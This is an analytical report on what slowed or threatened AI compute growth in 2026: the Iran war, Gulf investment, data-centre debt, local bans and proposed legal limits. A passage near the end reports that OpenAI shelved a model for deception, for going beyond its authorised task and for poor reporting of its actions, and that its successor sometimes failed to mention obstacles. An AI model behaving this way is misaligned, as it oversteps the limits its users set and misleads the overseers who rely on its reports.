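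Pan expects the United States to suffer too, because it is replacing Qatar's lost LNG exports with its own gas. Epoch AI's reply is more convincing in the short run. American export terminals were already at full capacity before the war, so they could not export more gas, and American prices had stayed stable. Pan's argument becomes stronger if the conflict lasts long enough for companies to build more terminals.

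### Data centres as targets

The data centres that Iran hit in March did not specialise in AI. A month later, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI cluster under construction near Abu Dhabi, in a video. The cluster is the first gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt campus led by the Emirati company G42, with OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco as partners. The site is close to an air base that hosts American troops.

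Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that the Gulf can defend its computing clusters. Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by May 6, and 403 of them, a little over 5%, got through. Even at that rate, if Iran aimed 20 drones at one cluster and each had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one would do so in about 64% of such attacks. However, a single drone would not necessarily stop a large cluster, and the Gulf states could protect it more heavily than the average target.

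The UAE was revising the project in response to the danger, six people told Reuters in September. It would probably spread the later phases over several sites instead of one campus of ten square miles, and it was considering air defences and underground buildings. Reuters could not determine how this would affect costs or completion dates. Several smaller sites can serve customers about as well as a single campus, but they are less suited to one very large training run, which needs fast connections between all its chips.

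Work on the first phase has continued. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on December 8 that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that commissioning was beginning and that the developer was preparing for the next phase. The first 200 megawatts were due to come into use in 2026, so they are roughly on schedule, though they might slip into early 2027.

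Saudi Arabia's projects have also gone ahead. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the state-backed company Humain announced in October that it would install around 27,000 Nvidia chips, with up to 84 megawatts of capacity, from late 2026. At the same ratio of chips to power, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would run about 64,000 chips. An Nvidia executive said the same month that the company's plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Nvidia sells the chips, so it has a reason to sound confident, but the finished buildings in Abu Dhabi support the claim.

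If the Gulf's building programme slows in 2027, the war will be only one possible cause. The US relaxed its chip export rules for the UAE in July, which should speed construction up. Hancock describes two pressures that could slow it: the resignation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had close ties to Gulf leaders, and a push in Congress for tighter chip controls.

The effect on worldwide research would be small. Epoch AI doubts that the Gulf would have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. If the war prevented that full 10% and the chips went nowhere else, the world would be about 24 days behind schedule, assuming training compute grows fivefold a year. In reality, most of the chips would go to other countries, as long as those had enough electricity.

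### Gulf money for American companies

In April, Epoch AI thought losing Gulf investment might matter more than any of the physical damage. Gulf states have reportedly invested or promised to invest up to $300 billion in AI, with tens of billions of dollars arriving each year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in a leaked 2025 memo that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to offer, and decided to seek some of it despite moral reservations. The UAE also agreed to invest in American data centres for Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, in return for access to Nvidia chips.

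Most of this money ultimately comes from oil and gas. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day went through the Strait of Hormuz. In April, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were exporting more than 5 million barrels a day through pipelines that avoid the strait. Oil rose from about $73 a barrel before the war to about $95 in late November, but 5 million barrels at the new price bring in only about a third of what 20 million did at the old one. The loss for the Gulf's AI investors is smaller than this suggests, because the 20 million barrels included Iraqi and Iranian oil and some tankers still get through the strait.

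The region's savings are the main buffer for its AI investment. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar own more than $5 trillion, so investing $50 billion a year in AI would take about 1% of their assets each year. Soliman argues that governments tend to invest more in a strategic industry when someone threatens it, as Taiwan did with chips. In May he also noted that a $20 billion data-centre partnership between Qatar's fund and the American investor Brookfield was going ahead.

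Soliman explains why Gulf governments want to continue, but says less about how long they can afford to. By December, the Council on Foreign Relations reported that the conflict was draining Gulf budgets. Gulf money was still paying for American AI projects, but "on tighter terms", and China was offering the region cheaper alternatives. Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf’s plans for life after oil* (2026) describes pressure on the reserves that were supposed to pay for the move away from oil. In September, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that Humain was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centres in Saudi Arabia. Companies raise outside money in good times too, but the more money the Gulf needs for its own projects, the less it has for American ones.

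Tighter terms do not immediately reduce a lab's compute. If an investor pays 20% less per share, the lab can raise the same amount by selling 25% more shares, and its existing owners bear the loss. A complete withdrawal by Gulf investors would directly reduce compute, but only modestly across the industry. Epoch AI expects worldwide spending on AI infrastructure to exceed $1 trillion a year soon, so losing $50 billion would mean about 5% less compute. As with lost European sales, that is a delay of about 12 days. For a single lab that relied on the Gulf for a fifth of its compute budget and found no replacement, the delay would be about seven weeks.

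### A short war and a long one

A short war would mainly have interrupted production, and AI would have recovered from that fairly quickly. Suppose the amount of AI compute in use triples every year, and every chip factory stops for three months and then resumes the output planned for that date. When production restarts, compute is three months behind schedule. A year later it is less than one month behind, and after another year about nine days, because the missing chips become a smaller share of the total as it grows. If the war also delayed the factories' expansion by three months, compute would stay three months behind.

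In a long conflict, the main risk shifts from shortages of materials to shortages of financing. Chipmakers can adapt to a loss of helium over time by signing contracts with American suppliers and recycling more of the gas, although they can't recycle much of what they use to find leaks. But each additional month of conflict uses up Gulf savings and gives investors another reason to demand a higher return. The Council on Foreign Relations also blames the conflict for higher inflation, and several central banks have raised interest rates in 2026. This makes borrowing more expensive for American companies that build data centres, even those with no connection to the Gulf.

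The long-term damage depends on whether the conflict reduces compute by a fixed proportion or slows its growth. A constant 10% shortfall would leave AI companies 24 days behind schedule, but if caution cut the yearly growth of training compute from 5-fold to 4.5-fold, they would fall another 24 days behind each year. Nothing reported so far amounts to a cut in growth of that size, but slower growth is the more worrying possibility because a low-grade conflict can raise costs for years without any single event that would make governments respond.

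### The spring forecasts and the evidence since

Moody's and Epoch AI disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Moody's emphasised the industry's dependence on one region, but judged that the industry was managing the immediate crisis with stocks, long-term contracts and recycling. Epoch AI accepted the dependence but predicted that chipmakers would spend what was needed to secure supplies. It concluded that even many more months of closure would probably not derail the growth of compute. Its article included a caveat about a dramatic escalation, and its author admitted to knowing little about helium.

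Moody's was right that helium production would not restart soon after a ceasefire, and Epoch AI seems to have been right that Asian chipmakers would find other suppliers. Pan predicted a lasting slowdown in the Gulf's AI projects. The UAE's decision to spread out its campus partly supports this prediction, but the first buildings are finished.

Chip prices are a poor test of these forecasts. Axios quotes a BlackRock note from the spring saying that prices of certain chip components had risen 17-fold in a year. The war had lasted less than two months by then, so it cannot have caused most of the increase, which BlackRock attributed to demand from data centres and defence. Shortages and strong demand both raise prices, but a shortage reduces the number of chips sold, while strong demand increases it. Output figures for the whole of 2026 from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix would therefore be more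 informative, though even record output could be lower than it would have been in peacetime.

The known evidence from the labs shows no sign of a severe shortage. Anthropic bought a large amount of short-term compute in the third quarter, so some was almost certainly available, and the period in which METR measured a speed-up at the company covers most of the war. Progress might have been slightly faster still in peacetime.

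No one has publicly attributed a delay in a particular model to the war. The reported causes of the Chinese labs' delays in late 2026 were American chip rules and defences against distillation. Among computing clusters, the later phases of the Abu Dhabi campus are the most likely to be late because of the war, since the UAE is redesigning them in response to Iranian attacks. The UAE has not published a new timetable, so this delay is still only a reasonable guess.

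The AI boom has probably protected chip production from the war. Chipmakers can outbid hospitals for helium and pay more for electricity because AI companies buy everything they make at very high margins. If demand for AI chips fell while the strait was still closed, the factories would need less helium but would also have less money to compete for it, so an interruption that the industry absorbed fairly easily in 2026 could do more damage.

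## The American data-centre boom: borrowed money and local opposition

Most of the demand that helped chipmakers outbid other buyers during the war comes from a few American companies. They build data centres years before they know how much revenue AI will bring in. To do this, they need investors who expect that revenue and communities that will accept the buildings. Both became harder to find in the autumn of 2026.

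### Spending ahead of revenue

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024. Most of this spending is on data centres, though some is unrelated to AI.

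Even these very profitable companies now borrow heavily. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) reports that the Bank puts the wider obligations of six companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, at just over $4 trillion. This total includes debt, leases, guarantees and purchase commitments. It is what the companies might have to pay, and the Bank doesn't expect them to lose that much.

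The labs are more exposed because they have no older business to support them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, almost half of which were payments to Microsoft. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster, reaching $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its operating loss that quarter was small. Fortune reports a net loss of $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares.

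The greater risk for Anthropic is its spending commitments. It disclosed about $895 billion of these in early November. A week later the total was $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with payments running to 2045 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)).

### How expected revenue becomes compute

A lab that expects more customers signs a contract for future computing power with a cloud company or developer, which borrows against the contract to buy land, power equipment and chips. When the data centre opens, the lab trains a model there and sells access to it. Those sales have to cover the rent, which the developer uses to repay its lenders. This is the same loop between revenue and compute, except that lenders fund the next few rounds before the revenue arrives.

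Anthropic will need to grow a lot to meet its contracts. Its third-quarter revenue, equivalent to $68 billion a year, would not cover the $70.7 billion it owes in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, even before it paid its staff. By the end of 2030 the total reaches $451.6 billion, an average of about $106 billion a year. Growth on that scale is plausible, since its revenue rose by nearly half in a single quarter.

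Anthropic's customers haven't made matching promises. Kahn (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, signed contracts guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. The company has been offering discounts to customers who agree to a minimum spend over several years.

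Some of Anthropic's own commitments are less firm than the total suggests. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share prospectus, which describes a deal for Anthropic to buy $1.25 billion of computing power a month until May 2029. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave after paying about $3.75 billion for the notice period, instead of more than $40 billion for the full term. But SpaceX could also take its chips back on the same notice, possibly in the middle of a training run.

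Some of the money also moves in a circle. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it renting that company's chips. The lab has raised money, the cloud company has gained revenue, and both look healthier to lenders, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Broadcom, which designs chips, may provide Anthropic with up to $42 billion in financing. If Anthropic got into financial trouble, Broadcom could lose both a borrower and a customer.

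### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank warns that stress in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others, though it found that spillovers between markets had been limited so far. It also thinks that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates by adding to the demand for capital, which would make the boom itself more expensive to finance. The war has raised rates too, through energy prices.

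Hoffman (2026), in *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, describes how such stress could start. Developers combine loans, insurance policies and payments that depend on construction milestones, and if one piece is missing, the project's lenders and insurers can lose money. An Oracle project in New Mexico came close to this when its electricity supply was late and Oracle told the developer that events beyond the company's control excused it from parts of the contract. According to 董, in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, people familiar with the loan thought Oracle would still have to pay its rent. One banker still expected other banks to ask for stronger protection.

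Riskier borrowers were already paying more by then. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is building a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar and promised 7.875% interest. Meta's excellent credit would once have reassured buyers. All four high-risk data-centre bond issues since July had been sold at a discount, compared with three of the ten before them. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that borrowing for AI worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. That fall of about 80% is large enough to take seriously, although monthly figures can mislead because a few enormous deals make up much of the total.

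Share prices followed in November, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, a drop of at least 10% from its recent peak (Stanciuc 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). *AI stocks getting crushed again*, a post on an investment blog (Mark 2026), put Nvidia about 35% below its October peak and Anthropic below the $83 at which it had sold its shares. Banks also tightened their terms for AI borrowers, even where a large cloud company guaranteed repayment, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026).

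None of this had visibly reduced construction by the largest companies. The four that Fitzgerald tracks left their plans for 2026 almost unchanged in October. Higher interest rates alone would hardly stop them, because an extra percentage point on $305 billion of bonds costs about $3 billion a year, less than half a percent of their investment. Tighter credit is mainly a problem for smaller developers. It would become a problem for the whole industry if lenders refused to lend at any reasonable rate.

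### If investors lost confidence

If disappointing revenue made companies cut back sharply, as the *International AI Safety Report* warns it might, unfunded plans would be the first to be cancelled, particularly those of developers with weak credit ratings or little experience. A developer that expects to earn 12% a year on a project has a comfortable margin if it borrows at 8% but none at 12%, and 董 reports that some projects were close to having no margin. Owners of half-finished data centres would probably complete the buildings and delay the chips, which are the most expensive part and are installed last.

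Existing data centres would keep running after a crash, because electricity costs so little compared with the rent from a chip that owners would usually do better to leave their chips on even if rents fell by 80%. Bankruptcy wouldn't change this, since the creditors would face the same choice. Compute would stop growing, but only after some months, because chips that companies had already paid for would continue to arrive. If growth then stopped for two years and resumed at the old rate, compute would stay two years behind its earlier trend.

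Individual labs could lose much more than the industry as a whole, because they would have to pay for their compute out of revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research. Suppose a lab with the same 20 to 80 split has revenue of $13.5 billion, spends $10 billion on compute and $3.5 billion on everything else, and breaks even. Then 30% of its business disappears and nobody will lend to it:

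1. Revenue falls to about $9.5 billion. After the other costs, about $6 billion remains for compute.
2. The remaining customers need $1.4 billion of compute instead of $2 billion. The lab serves them first, because they are now its only source of money.
3. Research gets about $4.5 billion instead of $8 billion, a cut of 43%.

At a lab that splits its compute evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, research would lose about half of its compute. The cut would be larger if the lab could not get out of its contracts.

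Lower chip rents could offset most of this. If rents fell by a third, the lab's $6 billion would buy what used to cost $9 billion, and research compute would be only about 6% lower. So a crash that ruined the owners of data centres might do little harm to a lab that rents by the month. Anthropic, however, has increasingly fixed its costs for years ahead.

Research could also shrink if investors left but customers stayed. If the lab's compute stayed fixed and usage grew by half each year, customers' share of that compute would rise from 20% to 30% after one year and 45% after two. Better methods would slow this rise by reducing the compute needed for each answer. A lab might also raise its prices or limit usage to protect its research, if its competitors were in the same position.

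### Cables and chips

Something similar happened to the telecoms industry around 2000. American companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, partly because of a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their products, much as Broadcom may now finance Anthropic. When the expected revenue didn't arrive, Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy.

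Most of the fibre had never carried any traffic, but it stayed in the ground. New owners bought it for a small fraction of what the original shareholders and lenders had spent on it, and the cheap capacity later helped online video and cloud computing grow.

Parekh puts peak investment in the AI boom at 3.6% of American GDP, compared with 1.1% for the internet and telecoms boom and 2.2% for the railways. A crash could therefore leave behind more equipment relative to the economy than the earlier booms did, but much of it would lose its value sooner. Fibre can last for decades, and engineers can multiply its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end, whereas a chip never gets faster. If new chips offer 40% more computation per dollar each year, a five-year-old chip is worth less than a fifth of its original price even if it still works.

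The buildings, cooling systems and grid connections would last much longer than the chips, and they take longer to obtain. After a crash of a year or two, labs could put new chips into data centres that already had power, and compute might grow unusually fast for a while (an overhang). Meanwhile, universities and smaller labs could afford chips that were previously too expensive for them. The comparison with telecoms is less encouraging for a slump of five years or more, because the old chips would be nearly obsolete by then and chipmakers that had lost their best customers would have developed fewer new ones.

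AI also has the advantage that its chips are already being used for research, whereas dark fibre had produced nothing when the crash came. The methods that labs have found using these chips would remain even if the labs went bankrupt and closed.

### Longer waits for larger projects

Epoch AI expects compute to grow more slowly even without a crash, because bigger projects take longer to get from planning to the release of the model that uses them.

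| Investment in compute | What a lab has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
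| About $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times. Epoch AI assumes that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because they don't know what it would earn. They pay for one step, see how much the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to fund the next. Longer lead times delay that information and therefore every later step.

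OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI's estimate with lead times is about 2035. A five-year delay may seem too long, given that the increase from $15 billion to a trillion is less than a hundredfold and should add less than two years of lead time. The explanation is that the waits add up:

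1. On a logarithmic scale, 2.2-fold growth is about a third of a tenfold increase. Each yearly step therefore makes the lead time about four months longer.
2. The first step takes four extra months, the second eight, the third twelve, the fourth sixteen and the fifth twenty.
3. Together that is 60 months, which moves the date from 2030 to 2035.

The result depends heavily on the first number. If a tenfold increase adds only four months, which Epoch AI also considers plausible, the same calculation gives a delay of about 20 months and a date around 2032. Builders can sometimes work much faster than the table indicates. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size would normally take up to two years.

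The argument is weaker where it assumes that investors wait for results. If a lab orders the later stages before it knows how the earlier ones have performed, the waits overlap, and the total delay is at most the extra lead time of the last project, which is less than two years. Anthropic already does something like this. Forlini reports that it has committed $125 billion to $150 billion to capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Borrowing against future revenue thus shortens the delay, but it commits the money before anyone knows the returns, which would also make a crash worse.

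### Forecasts of a slowdown

In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that the growth of training compute would soon slow because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models were hard to spread across many processors. CSET thought it almost certain that labs could not keep up the previous decade's pace. It expected researchers to rely more on better methods and specialised applications.

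CSET compared a well-known model from 2012 with one from 2020 that used 600,000 times as much compute, an increase of a little over fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* still put the growth rate at about fivefold a year in 2026, so by that measure growth has not slowed. CSET also cited a 2018 OpenAI estimate that compute had been doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year, which nobody has sustained. CSET was right that this steeper trend would not last, but wrong to expect that labs would then look for ways to do without more compute. They went on to use far more of it. The obstacles CSET described were real, but investors paid much more to overcome them than it had expected.

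Epoch AI's 2025 forecast mostly concerns the years after 2026, so it is too early to judge. So far, spending has grown faster than the forecast's starting assumption of 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's spending on compute would have risen from about $13 billion a year in mid-2025 to $29 billion a year by mid-2026, but the company committed about $50 billion for 2026. Anthropic's obligations for the year from October 2026 are almost three times its annual rate of spending on compute in the first half of 2026, though they include some costs other than compute.

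These figures measure spending, and some of the increase may reflect higher prices for memory and short-term rentals rather than more computation. A single lab can also grow faster than the industry by renting capacity that others have built, as Anthropic did from SpaceX, but only until the labs have rented everything available. There are some early signs of longer waits. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering data-centre capacity late, and the electricity for Oracle's New Mexico site was also late.

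### The votes against data centres

Local voters can block data centres even when lenders are willing to finance them. On November 3, 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count (Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026)). The industry lost all but one. Residents worried about electricity and water supplies, noise and the loss of land, as Trapnell reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

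Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five towns there, including Piqua and Urbana, banned all data centres, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. At the ratio of chips to power in the Saudi project described earlier, 25 megawatts would run about 8,000 AI chips, which is enough for experiments or for serving customers. A gigawatt campus is 40 times as large, so these four towns have excluded the biggest training clusters while still allowing smaller AI data centres. Some of the votes elsewhere were only advisory.

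The opposition began before November. New York had introduced a ban by July, and President Trump condemned it as a political move by Governor Kathy Hochul (Combs 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro restricted development by executive order in August after a proposal stalled in the legislature (Zimmermann 2026, *Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development*). Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, proposed rules in September but not a pause (Willis and Wintrode 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*).

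Opponents often delay a project rather than stop it. By March 2025, they had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks the campaigns. Opponents can also target a project's financing. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents collected signatures to force a vote, set for December 1, on bonds of up to $55 billion for two linked data-centre developments. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, notes that the vote would not directly decide whether anyone could build there. But a developer that lost its bonds would have to find other financing, which was hard to get in late 2026.

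### Federal help and its limits

In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centres (White House, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). The order helps most where a project needs federal land or an environmental review. States and towns make most land-use decisions, so a faster federal permit does little for a developer whose town has banned the project.

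A year later the administration addressed one cause of the opposition with its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to keep the costs of data centres off household electricity bills. Rowe (2026), in *Trump speaks about Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, reported that Trump was expected to announce that 23 governors had signed it. The pledge evidently didn't reassure voters in time for the November elections, perhaps because it was too recent to affect anyone's bill.

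After the votes, *How Trump can fight data center bans* (Overcash, 2026) argued that the president already had the legal power to override state moratoriums and should use it quickly. States would almost certainly challenge this in court, and the case could take longer than moving a project elsewhere. Trump instead threatened on November 20 to put "a tremendous tax" on companies that build data centres in other countries. He gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with his staff, according to *Trump Defends Data Centers* (Rainey, 2026). If he imposed the tax while American towns kept refusing projects, companies would have fewer places to build at home and would pay more to build abroad.

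### How much capacity the votes affect

The November 3 votes went against data centres in 40 places, but many of those places may have had no large project planned, so any estimate of the share of planned capacity at stake is rough. If a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $40 billion including chips, the four largest companies' spending in 2026 would pay for around 18 gigawatts. Some of that money goes abroad or to other uses, but other companies are also adding projects. A plausible total for the United States over three years is 50 gigawatts.

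| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places that would have had a large project | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Average size of each project | 100 megawatts | 300 megawatts | 500 megawatts |
| Capacity affected | 0.4 gigawatts | 3 gigawatts | 20 gigawatts |
| Share of 50 gigawatts | 1% | 6% | 40% |

The high case is very unlikely, because it assumes that each of these communities would have had a huge data centre. But a few large projects could easily change the middle estimate. At $40 billion a gigawatt, the Clarksville bonds alone could pay for 1.4 gigawatts, or nearly 3% of the total. With New York's ban and restrictions in other states, 5% to 10% seems a reasonable guess for late 2026.

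Developers can build most of that capacity elsewhere, since the United States has more than 19,000 towns and cities with their own governments. Suppose 10% of new capacity has to move and opens a year late, while the compute in use triples every year. About two-thirds of all compute would then be less than a year old, so total compute would be about 7% lower than otherwise, and the industry would be about three weeks behind schedule. That three-week delay would grow only if opposition spread to a larger share of projects.

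Local opposition could well spread. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres, and a statewide ban would be much harder to avoid than one in a single town. The votes have also affected projects far from Ohio, because investors sold AI shares after the results. The Bank of England lists uncertainty about the pace of data-centre construction among the causes of the recent swings in prices.

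Opposition also delays the projects that do go ahead, and how much time a lab loses depends on when it commits its money. If every project took six months longer to win approval, a lab that waited for the results of each stage before starting the next would lose two and a half years over five stages. A lab that had ordered all five in advance would lose only six months, but it would owe rent on all of them even if the customers didn't come.

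## Deliberate limits on AI development

Some labs and lawmakers want to slow AI development so that safety research has time to catch up. Lenders who turn down a data centre and towns that ban one can also slow it, but they usually have no view on how capable AI should become.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that observers expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old, especially at tasks done without human help.

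Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Kanchwala (2026) adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions properly. Both faults matter more in a model meant to work unsupervised for long periods.

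In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. According to its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file.

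Customers therefore waited about a month longer for a new Astra model, and two months at most. The loss to research was probably smaller. GPT-6.2 may be more capable than the model it replaced, and OpenAI could still learn from having trained GPT-6.1. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, distinguishes stopping deployment from stopping training. A lab that cancels a release loses some revenue and experience with users, but it keeps what it learned about building the model.

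### The SAFE AI Act

OpenAI set its own standard and could have lowered it. A draft bill in Congress, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, would let the government set limits instead. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on November 19, 2026, and Targeted News Service dates the draft text to December 2.

The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Europe's AI Act contains no such limit. The two rival bills in Congress apparently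 don't either, since Hashim and colleagues call this the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development.

To enforce a limit on capabilities, CAISI would need a reliable way to measure them, and existing measures are poor. Time horizons, for example, are unreliable above 16 hours. A limit on inputs could rely on counting chips, which is easier, but better methods make each chip more useful. Suppose CAISI let a company's effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, grow threefold a year. If the company's methods became twice as efficient in that year, it could still use 1.5 times as much training compute. If they became six times as efficient, the top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report*, it would exceed the limit without adding any chips.

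Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after it became law. The bill is very unlikely to become law before 2027, so limits on growth would begin in mid-2028 at the earliest. In 18 months, time horizons would grow about sixfold at the old doubling time of seven months, and about 35-fold at the 3.5 months measured for models from 2025.

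*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposed federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed. The bill has only one Republican backer so far, and its sponsors are still asking experts for comments.

### What piles up during a halt

A common objection to such limits is that progress would jump when they ended, because labs would have accumulated the means to move faster (an overhang). The economist Li Gan (2026) offers a simple way to calculate the jump in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do with it, and that research speed rises with the square root of research compute. Under these assumptions, a lab that stops its capability research for twelve months resumes with four times as much compute and works twice as fast as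 when it stopped.

Gan applies this to a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months at full speed, a figure based on the AI Futures Project's judgement rather than data. The table applies Gan's equations to halts at the start of the period and assumes that the lab then returns to using half its compute for capability research.

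| Length of halt | Compute at restart | Research speed at restart | Time from restart to the end | Final delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 1 times | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 4 times | 2 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16 times | 4 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64 times | 8 times | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year halt delays the final milestone by only about five months. After a three-year halt, labs would make progress in less than four months that would have taken them a year and a half without the halt.

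The doubled speed depends on the two assumptions. If compute grew 2.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI used for OpenAI's stock of compute, a lab would restart only about 1.5 times as fast. The assumption that compute keeps growing during a halt is also doubtful, since companies would probably buy fewer chips if no better models were coming. Gan acknowledges that the model leaves this out.

### Stopping research or stopping chips

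A limit on chip production avoids most of the overhang. Suppose that labs keep doing research for that year but the stock of chips stops growing, then resumes its old growth rate from the same level. By the same equations, the final milestone comes about seven months late, compared with five months when research halts. The delay is longer because labs have less compute in every later year, whereas halting research loses a single year in which they had relatively little compute. Halting both would delay the milestone by the full twelve months, and labs would restart at their old speed.

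AI Impacts also thinks that making compute more expensive creates no overhang, since labs then have nothing saved up to spend. The exception would be a production limit that left finished factories idle, because chipmakers could recover quickly, as in the earlier example of a short war.

### The old rate or the old path

AI Impacts describes two simple scenarios for a lab that pauses the growth of its training runs and later resumes it. In one, progress resumes at the old rate, so a year's pause leaves the lab a year behind for good. In the other, the lab quickly catches up with the path it would have followed without the pause.

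Catching up after a pause would be easy if capability depended mainly on compute and a lab could turn money into compute whenever it liked. If a training run in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4's would have produced a model nearly as good as GPT-4, then the smaller models built in between contributed little, and a lab could skip such steps after a pause.

The old rate is more likely if labs learn by building one model after another. A training run with 10^28 operations should go better if the lab did one a tenth of the size the year before. Successful models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and produce data, and a paused lab gets less of all three. AI Impacts concludes that the answer is somewhere in between but doesn't know where, and doubts that history offers a good comparison.

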